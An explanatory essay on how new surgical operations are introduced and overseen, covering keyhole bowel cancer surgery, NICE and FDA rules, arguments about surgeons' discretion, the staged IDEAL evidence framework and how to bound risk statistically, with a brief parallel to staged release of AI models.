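# Governing new surgical procedures in stages, and what it offers AI

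## How a new operation reaches patients

Before a company can sell a new medicine, a national regulator must examine the evidence that it is safe and that it works. Cousins, Richards and colleagues (2022) report in *Healthcare organization policy recommendations for the governance of surgical innovation* that surgery has no equivalent of the agencies that control medicines in Britain, the United States and the European Union. A surgeon can offer patients a new operation with only the hospital's agreement. The same is true of other interventional procedures, which are treatments or tests that cut, puncture or enter the body, or apply energy such as X-rays or ultrasound to it.

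Several controls partly fill the gap. Hospitals run committees that decide whether a clinician may start a new procedure, a national institute in England publishes guidance, and researchers have proposed a framework called IDEAL for gathering evidence as an operation spreads. Much of this is based on stage-gating, which means allowing wider use of something new only after evidence from narrower use has met a set requirement. AI developers face a similar problem when they decide how many people should have access to a new model, and how soon.

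### Keyhole surgery for bowel cancer

Until the 1990s, surgeons removed a bowel tumour through a long cut in the abdomen. In keyhole (laparoscopic) surgery, they pass a camera and long instruments through several small openings and take the tumour out through a shorter cut. *Minimally Invasive Surgery for Colorectal Cancer* (Holder-Murray and Dozois, 2011) dates the first report of the keyhole operation to 1991. Many surgeons soon became comfortable using the technique for benign disease, but they adopted it slowly for cancer.

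A case series describes what happened to a group of patients who all had the same treatment, with no comparison group. In one early series of keyhole cancer operations, the tumour grew back at the wound or an instrument opening in 21% of patients, compared with less than 1% after open surgery. The gas that surgeons pump into the abdomen may have been scattering cancer cells, or the surgeons may not yet have been skilled at the operation. A case series cannot be used to tell whether the operation or the surgeons' inexperience is to blame.

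A randomised trial assigns patients to treatments by chance, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Research groups started several such trials in the early 1990s, and seven large ones eventually compared keyhole with open surgery for colon cancer. The North American trial, COST, analysed 863 patients at 48 centres. *Current state of the art in laparoscopic colorectal surgery for cancer* reports that after three years 86% of the keyhole group and 85% of the open group were alive, and the cancer had come back in 16% and 19% respectively.

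The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) issues guidance to the National Health Service (NHS) in England. In December 2000, before most of these results were in, NICE preferred open surgery and allowed the keyhole operation only within a randomised trial. It later reviewed that guidance in *Laparoscopic surgery for the treatment of colorectal cancer (appraisal consultation document)*. By 2006 NICE had evidence from 19 randomised trials. Eight of them had information on regrowth at the instrument openings, with three cases in total. Keyhole operations took about 40 minutes longer, patients went home 2.6 days sooner, and the trials showed no difference in survival. In *Laparoscopic surgery for colorectal cancer* (2006), NICE recommended the technique as an alternative to open surgery, provided that only surgeons with proper training and regular practice used it.

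A NICE recommendation of this type normally requires the health service to pay for the treatment within three months. NICE's *Consideration of consultation responses on review proposal* records that the Department of Health waived this duty until October 2010 because too few surgeons had the training. The Association of Coloproctology of Great Britain and Ireland, the bowel surgeons' professional body, expected established surgeons either to go through a national training programme, which had begun in 2008, or to have done 20 keyhole cancer operations before the end of 2009. Under its criteria, given in *Laparoscopic Colorectal Cancer Surgery* (2021), the lead clinician of the cancer team and the hospital trust's chief executive both had to agree. When the waiver ended, nineteen years after the first report, the National Cancer Programme's *Bulletin* (2010) told cancer teams to offer suitable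 patients the choice or refer them elsewhere.

Byrne, Vincent and Faiz (2018), in *Inequalities in Implementation and Different Outcomes*, used English hospital records to trace the spread of keyhole surgery for bowel cancer. Its share of planned operations rose from 1.1% in 2002–03 to 50.8% in 2011–12. In this cohort study, which followed patients treated in ordinary practice rather than assigning them to a treatment, 1.5% of keyhole patients died within 30 days, against 2.9% after open surgery. The technique may not explain the gap, because the keyhole patients had fewer other illnesses and came from less deprived areas, and the randomised trials had found no difference in deaths. Byrne and colleagues accept the trials' finding. Patients in their records needed a further operation for a complication slightly more often after keyhole surgery (4.9% against 4.2%). The trials had not found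 this difference, perhaps because surgeons who volunteer for trials are better than average at the technique.

Keyhole surgery for bowel cancer is now routine. The National Bowel Cancer Audit (2025) reports that surgeons in England and Wales used it in 75% of major bowel cancer operations in 2023, up from 66% in 2019. These figures include robotic operations, which rose from 3% to 15% of the total over the same period.

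### Who could have stopped it

The surgeon could, by declining to start, and for some years many did decline where cancer was concerned.

Cousins and colleagues describe two local routes for a new procedure. One is through the hospital's new-procedure committee, which decides whether clinicians may start a procedure that is new to them or to the hospital, and on what conditions. The other treats the first cases as research and goes through a research ethics committee, an independent body that must approve a study on patients before it starts. On the research route, the surgeon must give patients written information, report adverse events and have a sponsor who answers for the study. The requirements of the hospital route are much less clear. Historically, surgeons have seldom chosen the research route.

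NICE's 2000 guidance restricting keyhole surgery for bowel cancer to trials had less effect than its wording suggests. In 2005–06, while it was still in place, surgeons used keyhole surgery for 8.2% of planned bowel cancer operations, according to Byrne and colleagues. Trials are unlikely to account for all of them, because the main British trial had stopped recruiting in 2002.

The payer did not slow adoption much either. During the funding waiver, the keyhole share rose from 13.4% (2006–07) to 39.7% (2009–10). The waiver removed payers' duty to fund the operation but still allowed them to fund it. Payers elsewhere have been firmer. *No Surgical Innovation Without Evaluation* (Hirst, Philippou and colleagues, 2019) lists refusals to reimburse among the consequences of poor surgical evidence.

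Courts get involved last, after a patient has suffered harm and sued. The usual claim is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to meet the standard of care. That standard is the conduct the law requires of a reasonably competent practitioner. An award of damages may well make surgeons and hospitals hesitate to perform the operation again, though it does not ban it.

Controls on surgical procedures in the United States are also indirect. Darrow's *Explaining the Absence of Surgical Procedure Regulation* lists state regulation of surgeons and facilities, federal regulation of the drugs and devices they use, and private gatekeeping.

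Stopping an operation already in use depends on somebody counting results. An audit compares care with standards fixed in advance and returns the figures to hospitals so that they can improve. For example, the National Bowel Cancer Audit's *State of the Nation Report* (2025) includes the standard that no more than 6% of patients should die within 90 days of major surgery; in 2023, 2.5% did. A registry is a database meant to record every patient who has a given procedure or device, and their outcomes.

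Early registry results can be too reassuring, as they were for a later bowel operation, transanal total mesorectal excision. Surgeons free a low rectal tumour partly from below, through the anus. An international registry collected short-term results on 2,653 patients treated between 2014 and 2018, and surgeons had left cancer at the cut edge in only about 4%, according to *The ACPGBI recommends pause for reflection on transanal total mesorectal excision*. Long-term results were scarce. Then reports from Norway described cancer returning in the pelvis more often than expected, sometimes in several places at once. Recurrence takes years to appear, so a registry of short-term results was unlikely to detect it. Norway had a moratorium in 2019, and the British and Irish association proposed a pause in 2020, according to *Oncological outcomes after transanal total mesorectal excision for rectal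 cancer*. The association is a professional body, and no regulator backed its recommendation.

### Four questions, and how drugs and devices answer them

Because so many parties can slow or stop the use of a new operation, it helps to ask the same four questions about each control: what triggers it, what evidence is needed to pass it, how exposure is limited until then, and who has the power to halt use.

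New drugs reach patients through a fairly clear sequence, which *Challenges and potential solutions to the evaluation, monitoring, and regulation* (Roberts, Zygun and colleagues, 2019) describes for North America. The manufacturer tests the substance in animals and must then get the regulator's permission before giving it to any person. Phase I tests safety and dose in a small group of healthy volunteers. Phase II moves to patients with the disease, often in a randomised trial, to see whether a larger study is feasible and whether the drug changes a biological marker. Phase III randomises hundreds to thousands of patients, and the regulator uses those results to decide whether the drug may go on sale. Phase IV monitors for rare harms afterwards. The most important point for the comparison with surgery is that a drug's development ends before its general use begins.

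The requirements for bringing a device to market are looser. The Congressional Research Service (2013) describes two main routes for moderate- and high-risk devices in the United States. The maker can run clinical studies and apply for approval, or it can obtain clearance by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which costs much less and takes less time. *Regulatory approval of new medical devices*, a cross-sectional study, found that clearance was the more common route and that it often came before the first published clinical study. In the European Union, the manufacturer puts a CE mark on the device to declare that it meets the legal requirements. For riskier devices, an independent organisation must first check that claim.

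Both gates apply to products. A surgeon may use a properly cleared stapler in an operation that nobody has evaluated.

| | Drug | Device | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the gate | A plan to give a new substance to people, and later to sell it | A plan to sell a device that carries more than low risk | Whatever the hospital counts as new, often a first use there or by that clinician |
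| What evidence opens it | Trials in patients, usually randomised | Clinical studies, or likeness to a device already on sale | No fixed requirement |
| How exposure is limited until then | In general, only trial participants receive it | Before sale, mainly study participants, if there is a study | Few surgeons know how to do it; the hospital may add conditions |
| Who has power to stop | The regulator | The regulator | The surgeon and the hospital directly; payers, professional bodies and courts indirectly |

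Andreoletti and Bina (2022), in *A defense of surgical procedures regulation*, give the example of a patient with lower back pain. If she chooses a painkiller, a public agency has reviewed the trials behind it, but if she chooses surgery, there may be no trials, and no agency has reviewed whatever evidence there is. They call this a double standard, a complaint critics of surgery have made since the 1970s.

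### Why operations are harder to test

Part of the double standard has a practical explanation. A drug's formula stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas surgeons keep altering an operation long after they have adopted it. They change a step or an instrument, or extend the operation to patients they would once have turned away. Roberts and colleagues describe how this makes it hard to decide when to start a trial. An early trial standardizes a technique that is still improving, but if the trial starts late, surgeons have already made up their minds and will not randomize patients.

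Results also depend on the operator. Surgeons and their teams improve with experience of a procedure (the learning curve), so the results of an early trial partly reflect inexperience. In the keyhole bowel trials, surgeons had to switch to open surgery in 20% of cases on average, yet experts told NICE that an experienced surgeon could keep the rate below 10%, which makes it hard to give a single rate for the operation itself. The anaesthetist, the nurses and the care on the ward also affect the outcome, but trial reports often leave them out. Roberts and colleagues cite a survey of 120 surgical trials in which fewer than 40% gave data on anaesthetic management or care after the operation.

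Preferences also make randomised trials harder to run. Surgeons can be keen on a new technique, and patients hear about it from friends or the internet. Roberts and colleagues give the example of a bulge in the abdominal part of the aorta, the body's main artery, which surgeons can repair through an open cut or from inside the vessel. Some younger patients who are fit for the open operation refuse it, although the less invasive repair commits them to lifelong monitoring and may do worse in the long run. Patients with such firm preferences do not volunteer for a trial that assigns their operation at random. Money is another obstacle. A drug company pays for trials of a product it hopes to sell, but an operation, as Andreoletti and Bina point out, has no obvious sponsor.

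Still, the keyhole bowel trials did happen, and Andreoletti and Bina think many more could. They suggest leaving a run-in period out of the analysis, so that early mistakes do not count against the technique, or admitting only highly specialised centres. Their example of why trials are worth the trouble is keyhole surgery for arthritic knees. American surgeons were performing it hundreds of thousands of times a year, at about $5,000 each, before a trial compared it with a sham operation, which imitates surgery without the part meant to help, and found that the real operation did no better.

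It is uncertain how many surgical questions randomised trials could settle. The least optimistic review that Andreoletti and Bina cite estimates that well-designed trials could in principle settle 40% of treatment questions involving surgical procedures, a figure it describes as conservative. For the rest, and for the years before any trial can start, the evidence has to come from case series, cohort studies and registries. The IDEAL framework tries to put these in a sensible order.

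## Should surgeons or a regulator decide?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the products doctors use, but largely leaves it to doctors how they use them. Congress wrote this limit, known as the practice-of-medicine exemption, into law for devices in 1997. Under *Practice of medicine* (2024), section 396 of the U.S. Code's title on food and drugs, nothing in the federal act on these products may "limit or interfere with the authority of a health care practitioner" to use a "legally marketed device" on a patient for any illness, as long as the two have a legitimate practitioner-patient relationship.

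Suppose the FDA clears a stapler for joining two lengths of bowel. A surgeon then thinks of treating obesity by joining the bowel at a new place, so that food bypasses much of it. The surgeon may go ahead, although nobody has reviewed the bypass. Even if the FDA had cleared the stapler for a quite different purpose, the surgeon could still use it off-label, meaning for a purpose the regulator has not approved. The company must obey FDA restrictions on sale and labelling and may not promote unapproved uses. But surgeons mostly learn operations from one another, so a new one can spread without advertising.

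A dispute over electric shocks tested how far the exemption goes. The Judge Rotenberg Center in Massachusetts used a device that shocks patients with severe mental disabilities to stop them injuring themselves or attacking others. In 2020 the FDA banned such devices for that purpose but left them available for others, such as helping smokers quit. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban by two votes to one in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2021). The majority reasoned that a device on sale for smokers is still "legally marketed", so doctors may use it for anything. In the majority's view, the FDA could ban the device completely or leave it alone. The dissenting judge thought a device could be legal to market for one purpose and illegal for another. After all, the FDA already applies stricter rules to one kind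 of electrical stimulator when the maker intends it for depression than for insomnia.

Congress then gave the FDA the power the court had denied it. Since December 2022, the U.S. Code's *Banned devices* has allowed the agency to ban a device for particular intended uses. The FDA proposed the shock ban again in 2024, and Disability Scoop's *FDA May Finalize Ban On Shock Devices* (2026) reported in May that the agency's agenda listed a final rule for that month. The amendment narrows the exemption but changes little for surgery, because the power still applies only to devices. The FDA can't use it to stop an operation that needs only ordinary scalpels and stitches. By the dissenting judge's count, the FDA had also used its banning power only three times in 45 years.

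States regulate medical practice itself. State medical boards can discipline surgeons who fall below professional standards, and Virginia can disqualify a surgeon permanently, according to The Regulatory Review's *How Regulation Can Improve Surgery*. New York requires surgeons who operate outside hospitals to report adverse events within three business days. These rules cover surgeons and premises, and no state agency approves new operations. States could go further. Before the Rotenberg Center could shock a patient, for example, Massachusetts required certificates from several practitioners, peer review, the agreement of a human rights committee and a court's finding that the treatment was appropriate.

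Britain reaches a similar result in a different way. Regulators control drugs and devices, while each NHS hospital's medical director is responsible for governing new procedures there. *The governance of surgical innovation in the UK National Health Service* (Blazeby, Richards and colleagues, 2026) reports that NICE gives guidance on about 30 new procedures a year and that hospital committees decide largely on their own. The study followed five English hospitals for 12 months, during which their committees considered 35 procedures. NICE guidance existed for 16 of these. The committees followed it for 10 and mostly set lighter conditions than NICE had for the other six.

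### Darrow's explanation

Surgeons in the United States perform about 64 million procedures a year, counting tooth extractions, and none of these procedures needs an agency's approval. Darrow offers six explanations for this and finds most of them incomplete.

Drugs need approval even though the doctors who prescribe them train for years and can be sued by patients, so the same controls on surgeons don't make approval unnecessary for new operations. Surgeons have to adapt an operation to the patient, but a surgical trial can restrict who enters it, just as a drug trial does. Randomised trials are harder to run in surgery, partly because surgeons are better at the operation they prefer. Darrow proposes randomising patients to surgeons, so that each surgeon performs only the operation he or she is good at.

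He gives most weight to the structure of the industry, which leaves operations without a sponsor like a drug's. Surgeons work in many small, fairly independent practices, and a surgeon who paid for a trial could not recover the money, even though surgical practice as a whole would benefit.

Patents on surgical methods might have helped, but in 1996 Congress barred their enforcement against surgeons and hospitals. Samuel Pallin, an Arizona eye surgeon, had patented a method of cataract surgery that needed no stitches. He reportedly wanted a royalty of $5 per operation, less than the $17 that the stitches cost. When he sued another surgeon for infringement, doctors' organisations lobbied Congress for the ban.

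The remaining explanation is that a federal agency regulating operations would face constitutional uncertainty. The federal government may regulate commerce between states, but American law has traditionally treated medical practice as a local matter. The states could still regulate operations, and the federal government could pay for research.

Darrow uses Haglund's deformity, a bony bump on the back of the heel, to show how the lack of regulation affects the evidence. Surgeons have written about it since at least 1928. In 2012 a team looking for the best operation found 876 articles, of which only 15 reported usable results on ten or more patients. None of the 15 was a prospective randomised controlled trial, and follow-up ranged from three months to 20 years. Twelve covered open surgery, and they described 14 approaches between them. Only one study recorded whether the surgeon had removed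 the fluid-filled sac behind the heel, so nobody could tell whether removing it helps.

For all this, Darrow does not propose an approval agency. He wants federal agencies to gather and analyse evidence, in four ways:

- The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a federal research body, would look for gaps in the evidence on common operations and carry out or fund studies to fill them.
- Surgeons or hospitals would report adverse events nationally, as drug and device makers must.
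- Regulators would encourage or require standard terms, and might recommend standard outcome measures, so that researchers could compare studies.
- Analysts would search hospital and insurance records for signs of harm, as the FDA already does for drugs.

The money probably matters most. The same research agency had already commissioned a review of treatments for torn shoulder tendons, which found the evidence too limited for firm conclusions. Four years later, a follow-up report found that researchers had published very few new studies, even though the review had pointed out the gap.

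### The case for the surgeon's discretion

Some innovation cannot wait for permission, because a surgeon may find a problem during an operation that no standard technique fits and have to devise a solution on the spot. London (2006), in *Cutting Surgical Practices at the Joints*, argues for more formal evaluation of surgery but accepts that a responsible surgeon may be obliged to innovate in such a case.

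Patients also vary in ways that no one writing a protocol can foresee. *Oversight in Surgical Innovation* (Gupta, Muskens and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a patient whose internal organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement. To remove the gallbladder by keyhole surgery, the surgeon has to make the openings for the instruments in different places. The surgeon, unlike a distant committee, knows this patient's anatomy. Surgeons make many such adjustments, and some turn out to be worth keeping. If each one needed permission, patients would go on getting the older version while surgeons waited for approval.

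It is also unclear what a regulator would approve, since an operation, unlike a pill, keeps changing. J. W. Love, quoted by London, described operations in 1975 as "conceptual plans that require execution". Surgeons do not even share a definition of innovation, according to *Surgeon views regarding the adoption of a novel surgical innovation*, a systematic review.

Surgical exceptionalism is the view that differences of this kind between operations and drugs justify treating surgery differently. London separates three versions of it. In the strong version, every operation is unique, so all surgery is innovation and there is no standard practice to compare it with. The moderate version is that rules built for drugs would delay surgeons, stifle innovation and end up hurting patients. The weak version is the same claim, limited to conditions for which surgeons have no good established treatment.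 Gupta and colleagues use the term more narrowly, to mean leaving the decision to the operating surgeon alone.

### The case for outside review

The surgeon who invents an operation usually also chooses the patients, performs it and judges whether it worked. London describes how this can mislead even an honest surgeon, who may pick patients likely to do well, or credit the operation with a recovery that would have happened anyway. Successes are also more likely to be published than failures. Small changes in technique then look more important than they are, which encourages surgeons to make more such changes.

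Professional rewards also encourage surgeons to introduce new procedures. Reitsma (2004), in *Evidence-Based Surgery*, describes conferences that favor new approaches and journals that reserve sections for them. Surgeons feel they must innovate to protect their status, reputation and income, and they have "carte blanche" to introduce untested procedures. Some also take money from the company whose device the new operation needs.

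Patients can do little to correct for any of this. To give proper consent, a patient has to know that the operation is new, what evidence supports it and how much experience the surgeon has. She normally depends on the surgeon for all this information, and some of the risks are still unknown.

Surgery for obesity shows how long that ignorance can last. One early bowel bypass looked promising, but surgeons abandoned it after patients developed liver failure and other severe complications. *Navigating uncharted territory in surgical innovation* (Papadia, De Cian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 57 studies, covering 10,754 patients, of newer non-standard operations that reroute or shorten the bowel. The median gap between the first operation and the first publication was five years. Only eight studies reported results at five years or later, although malnutrition is among the long-term risks.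 The reviewers judged 56 of the 57 studies to be at high risk of bias.

These figures strongly suggest that surgeons left to themselves produce poor evidence. But forty-seven of the studies reported approval from an ethics committee, so approval alone evidently did not produce good research. In one case the approval dated from 2020, though the operation was first performed in 2013. Only six studies had an entry in a public trial registry when patients enrolled. An entry would have let outsiders see what the researchers planned to measure.

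### How much oversight each argument rules out

London answers the strong form of exceptionalism with a dilemma. Surgeons defend their freedom to vary operations because they think variation brings progress. But if every operation really is unique, nobody can compare it with earlier ones to know whether the changes are improvements. If surgeons can make the comparison, surgery is not so exceptional, and the dispute is then about which methods of comparison are reliable and practical. This seems right, but it doesn't refute the moderate version, because a rule can do more harm than good even where comparison is possible.

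Much of the case for surgeons' discretion is an argument against drug-style approval, in which a regulator licenses a fixed product. Variation between patients, frequent small changes and problems of definition make it hard to write down an operation and approve it once. A surgeon who moved an instrument opening might need to apply again. But these problems don't stop a hospital from recording the results of every case, or a colleague from reviewing a plan beforehand. Not every difference matters, either. London's test is whether a change is likely to affect how well patients do, so switching to blue gloves would not count.

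Some methods of evaluation work well even while a technique is changing. London mentions tracker trials, which follow a technique as surgeons develop it, and databases that record patients' details as they are treated. Statistical predictions from one such database, at Duke University, agreed well with three major randomised trials of heart bypass surgery. Databases are most reliable when the operation has a large effect and doctors understand how the disease progresses without it.

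Emergencies are a reason against requiring even a light review before an operation, but not against review afterwards. If a surgeon improvises in an emergency and then plans to do the same for the next patient, the improvisation is no longer an emergency measure.

Every kind of advance review adds some delay and cost. Gupta and colleagues describe national committees as very costly and slow, with members far removed from the patient. A surgeon's own department can decide quickly, but may have the same interest in the new operation as the surgeon. Gupta and colleagues also cite a policy at The Hospital for Sick Children under which the department chair had to approve innovations and the hospital tracked outcomes. Many of the surgeons who used the policy found it easy and said it encouraged them to innovate. These are only the surgeons' opinions and don't show how patients fared, but they are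 some evidence that oversight need not stifle new ideas.

Bias and professional rewards are good reasons for someone other than the surgeon to look at the evidence, but they do not settle who that should be. Karpowicz, Bell and Racine (2016), in *Ethics oversight mechanisms for surgical innovation*, reviewed the published arguments for and against the various mechanisms and found that these arguments typically rest on common sense and speculation. They concluded that nobody could yet make a convincing case that any one mechanism is best. Local committees may be too lenient. In the five hospitals that Blazeby and colleagues followed, committees turned down one of the 22 procedures that had no national guidance and approved 18 for standard care with audit. Without results for the patients, though, it is hard to say how many of those approvals were mistakes.

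### Between the two

Gupta and colleagues would match the level of review to the risk. The surgeon operating on the patient with mirror-image organs could decide alone, after talking to the rest of the team. The department would review a kidney transplant into an abdomen badly scarred by radiation, because the main doubts are technical. The hospital's ethics committee would review the case if the patient could not consent, and a regional or national committee would do so if the surgeon's programme had financial ties to the maker of the instrument. Surgical societies had no such committees when Gupta and colleagues wrote. A study meant to compare two techniques would go through ordinary research review.

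Other compromises already exist. The IDEAL framework recommends that surgeons collect different evidence as an operation moves from its first patients to general use. NICE reviews the evidence nationally and recommends conditions for using a procedure but cannot veto it. A hospital committee can refuse a procedure, but only in its own hospital. If surgeons go ahead, registries can track their patients.

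## The IDEAL framework: evidence in stages

In 1996 *The Lancet* published a commentary, "Surgical research or comic opera", that mocked how surgeons tested their operations. Surgeons replied angrily that randomised trials faced special problems in surgery. McCulloch, Feinberg and colleagues write in *Progress in clinical research in surgery and IDEAL* that researchers investigated this complaint and found it partly justified.

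Between 2007 and 2009, a group met at Balliol College, Oxford, to work out what should happen before a randomised trial of a new operation. They produced IDEAL, which stands for Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study, and published it in three *Lancet* papers in September 2009. The third paper, *No surgical innovation without evaluation: the IDEAL recommendations* (McCulloch, Altman and colleagues, 2009), describes the stages that new operations already tended to go through and recommends a type of study for each. McCulloch and colleagues did not expect to change how surgeons innovate any time soon, so they fitted the research to existing practice. They also worried that unrealistic standards would hold back new operations.

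Hirst and colleagues updated the framework in 2019 after two rounds of questionnaires and a meeting in Oxford. The 56 participants included surgeons, trial specialists, ethicists, journal editors and people from the device industry. The update added advice on research before the first patient and on the ethics of each stage. It also recommended starting registries early instead of in the last stage.

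### The stages

| Stage | Main question | Patients and surgeons | Usual study | Ready to move on when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-IDEAL | Does it do what it should outside a patient? | No patients | Tests on simulators, animals or dead bodies; computer models | Researchers have done every feasible study likely to reveal an avoidable risk |
| 1. Idea | What is the new treatment, and why do patients need it? | Fewer than 10 patients; one surgeon or a small team at one centre | Case report | The operation is technically possible and looks safe and promising |
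| 2a. Development | Is the technique stable enough for others to copy? | Rarely more than 30 patients; a few surgeons, usually at one centre | Small prospective cohort study | Surgeons plan no more major changes |
| 2b. Exploration | Have researchers dealt with whatever might make a randomised trial fail? | From about 100 to a few hundred patients; many surgeons at several centres | Larger prospective cohort study, or a small trial to test feasibility | Surgeons agree on the design of a trial and are willing to take part |
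| 3. Assessment | How does it compare with current practice? | Many patients and surgeons at several centres | Randomised trial | There is sound evidence of how well it works, and a list of what to watch for |
| 4. Long-term study | Are there rare or late harms, or changes in how surgeons use it? | All eligible patients and surgeons | Registry | No fixed end |

In a prospective study, researchers decide what to record before they treat the patients, whereas a retrospective study relies on whatever is in existing patient notes. The stages can overlap, and surgeons who encounter serious problems may have to go back a stage.

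Pre-IDEAL work is outside the numbered stages because the studies are too varied for one set of rules. Researchers should follow the usual ethical rules for animal experiments. They should also check the assumptions behind their tests, because a simulator based on a typical body may not reveal risks to patients with a different build.

Stage 1 starts with the first patient, sometimes in an emergency. According to the 2009 paper, research ethics approval is inappropriate at this point, but the surgeon still needs the patient's full consent and should tell the hospital if there is time. Under the stricter update, a planned first use should follow the rules of both the hospital and the research ethics committee.

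Both versions want surgeons to report the first cases whether they go well or badly. A surgeon who hears that a colleague's idea failed can avoid trying it on another patient. The 2009 paper proposed an online register and said surgeons could choose to report bad results anonymously, as pilots and other aviation staff in Britain can. Hirst and colleagues were still asking for registration ten years later. They acknowledge that openness could expose surgeons to lawsuits, and suggest legal protection like that for transport accident investigations.

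In stage 2a, surgeons deliberately keep changing the operation. They should first publish a protocol and get approval from a research ethics committee, then report every case in order, with the date and reason for each change. A two-surgeon team developing robotic removal of the oesophagus (the gullet) did this from its first robotic case. It listed blood loss, operating time, complications and other results for each patient, and explained why it had turned some patients down.

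Stage 2b takes the operation to more hospitals, where surgeons may disagree about who should have it. The study still needs ethics approval, and Hirst and colleagues recommend that an independent group watch the results. The study mainly tests whether a randomised trial is possible and what it should measure. In one such study, at 20 centres, women with fibroids (benign growths in the womb) chose between removal of the womb, removal of the fibroids alone, and treatment with focused ultrasound. Complications and early recovery differed so much that doctors could no longer be neutral about them, which ruled them out as the main outcome of a trial. Quality of life at six months was so similar that a trial would have needed an enormous number of patients to detect a difference. A trial could still compare how often the fibroids came back.

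Stage 3 is the randomised trial, with ethics approval and independent oversight. It should begin soon after the technique settles and before most surgeons have taken it up. The 2009 paper allows for exceptions, such as ether for anaesthesia, which was such an obvious advance that it didn't need a trial. Where surgeons can't randomise patients, hospitals might switch to the new operation in a random order, or researchers might match each patient with a similar one who had a different treatment.

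By stage 4, the operation is part of ordinary care and no longer comes under research ethics rules, though patients may still need to consent to the use of their data. Registries can reveal harms that a trial was too small or too short to detect. They can also show "indication creep", in which surgeons start operating on kinds of patients for whom there is little evidence.

A variant, IDEAL-D, adapts the framework to devices. Makers can do more development before a device is used in its first patient, so most changes should come in the preclinical stage. More surgeons and hospitals may take part in stage 2a than with a new technique. Rival companies also tend to develop similar products at the same time, each with its own small group of doctors. A shared registry would combine their results sooner, but the companies are wary of showing their data to competitors.

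### A Dutch example of stage 2a

The standard keyhole operation for cancer of the oesophagus goes through the chest, and up to 35% of patients have lung complications afterwards. Surgeons at Radboud University Medical Centre in the Netherlands tried a technique that avoids the chest, freeing the upper part of the oesophagus through a cut in the neck and the lower part through small openings in the abdomen. Japanese and Chinese surgeons had already published case series of the technique, but nobody had used it outside Asia.

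Vercoulen, van Veenendaal and colleagues (2024) report on the team's first 75 patients in *Minimally Invasive transCervical oEsophagectomy (MICE) for oesophageal cancer*. The surgeons designed an online form for reviewing each operation step by step and noting what to do differently next time. As a result, they began to monitor the nerves to the voice box during surgery, tried other cameras and a different order of steps, and switched to the chest sooner when the neck route proved difficult. They also extended the operation to tumours lower in the oesophagus.

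Twelve patients (16%) had lung complications, and the new join leaked in five (7%). The main problem was with the nerves to the voice box. After surgery, 33 patients (44%) had a paralysed vocal cord, although 30 of them had recovered a year later. The team most recently changed how it handled the left nerve, to protect its blood supply.

This is roughly what stage 2a should produce, because another hospital can see which harm to expect and what the surgeons did about it. But the record is incomplete, since the team filled in only 18 of its review forms for 75 operations. IDEAL also calls for a full ethics review at this stage, which the team did not have because the local committee ruled that the Dutch law on research with human subjects did not apply.

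Without a comparison group, the study can't show whether the neck route is better for the lungs, or how much of the nerve damage came from inexperience. Surgeons doing the chest operation needed 119 cases before their complication rates levelled off. Vercoulen and colleagues plan to compare the two operations in a stage 3 trial, through an international group that will first try to agree on the technique and which patients should have it.

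### How much harm each stage could miss

A small study without a single serious complication is less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a complication affects each patient with probability *p*. The chance that *n* patients all escape it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. If none of *n* patients comes to harm, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3/*n* (the 95% upper bound).

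| Stage | Patients, none harmed | True rate could still be | Chance of seeing no case of a complication that affects 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 28% | 91% |
| 2a | 30 | 10% | 74% |
| 2b | 300 | 1% | 5% |
| 4 | 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost zero |

(The first row uses the exact formula, because the shortcut is too rough for nine patients.)

For example, none of the 75 Dutch patients died within 30 days, which is compatible with a true death rate of up to about 4%. Two had died by 90 days.

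The rule assumes that future patients face the same risk as those in the study. This may not be true of early studies, because surgeons pick patients who are likely to do well. Once less experienced surgeons start operating on sicker people, the real rate could be higher than the bound. Studying many patients doesn't help much if the follow-up is too short, as with the registry of transanal bowel operations.

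Comparing two operations takes many more patients than noticing a common harm. Suppose the standard operation has a complication rate of 4% and the new one halves it to 2%. A trial would need about 1,140 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. This is one reason for stage 2b, which gives researchers an estimate of the likely effect before they decide how big the trial should be.

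### Should randomisation start with the first patient?

Under IDEAL, dozens or even hundreds of patients may have a new operation before anyone compares it with the old one in a full randomised trial. Thomas Chalmers, an American physician, had been arguing against this kind of delay since the 1960s. His letter to *The Lancet*, *When should randomisation begin?* (Chalmers, 1968), suggested that doctors should use poorly evaluated treatments only within randomised trials until their effects were known. By 1977 he had reduced this to a slogan, "randomize the first patient" (Dickersin and Chalmers, 2014, *Thomas C Chalmers (1917-1995)*). When he developed prostate cancer, he insisted on being treated in a randomised trial.

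*The challenges faced in the design, conduct and analysis of surgical randomised controlled trials* (Cook, 2009) sets out Chalmers's reasons for randomising from the first patient. If nobody knows which treatment is better, randomisation guarantees each patient a fair chance of getting the better one. It is also hard to inform the first patients properly about an operation whose risks are still unknown. And the longer researchers wait, the more surgeons will have made up their minds about which treatment is better.

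Cook also gives the example of tying off the internal mammary artery, which runs down the inside of the chest wall, to treat angina. The operation was once popular, but some 20 years after surgeons first proposed it, two small randomised trials found that it did no better than placebo surgery. Earlier trials of the same size might have saved many people a useless operation.

McCulloch and colleagues argue that no comparison is valid until surgeons have stopped improving the technique. An early trial may test a version that nobody uses any more, and the surgeons' inexperience counts against the new operation. When a trial of more extensive surgery for stomach cancer found more complications than earlier studies had, critics said that the surgeons were still learning.

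This is a good argument about what can be learned from an early trial, but a weaker answer to Chalmers's ethical point. If the first patients are likely to do worse because the surgeon is still learning, giving all of them the new operation is harder to defend than giving it to half. Some first patients are an exception because they have no good alternative.

IDEAL's approach to very small studies seems right on practical grounds. If surgeons randomised the 30 patients of a typical stage 2a study, they would have 15 in each group and would probably miss even a tripling of the complication rate, from 10% to 30%. The careful record of changes that stage 2a calls for is likely to be more useful to the next surgeon.

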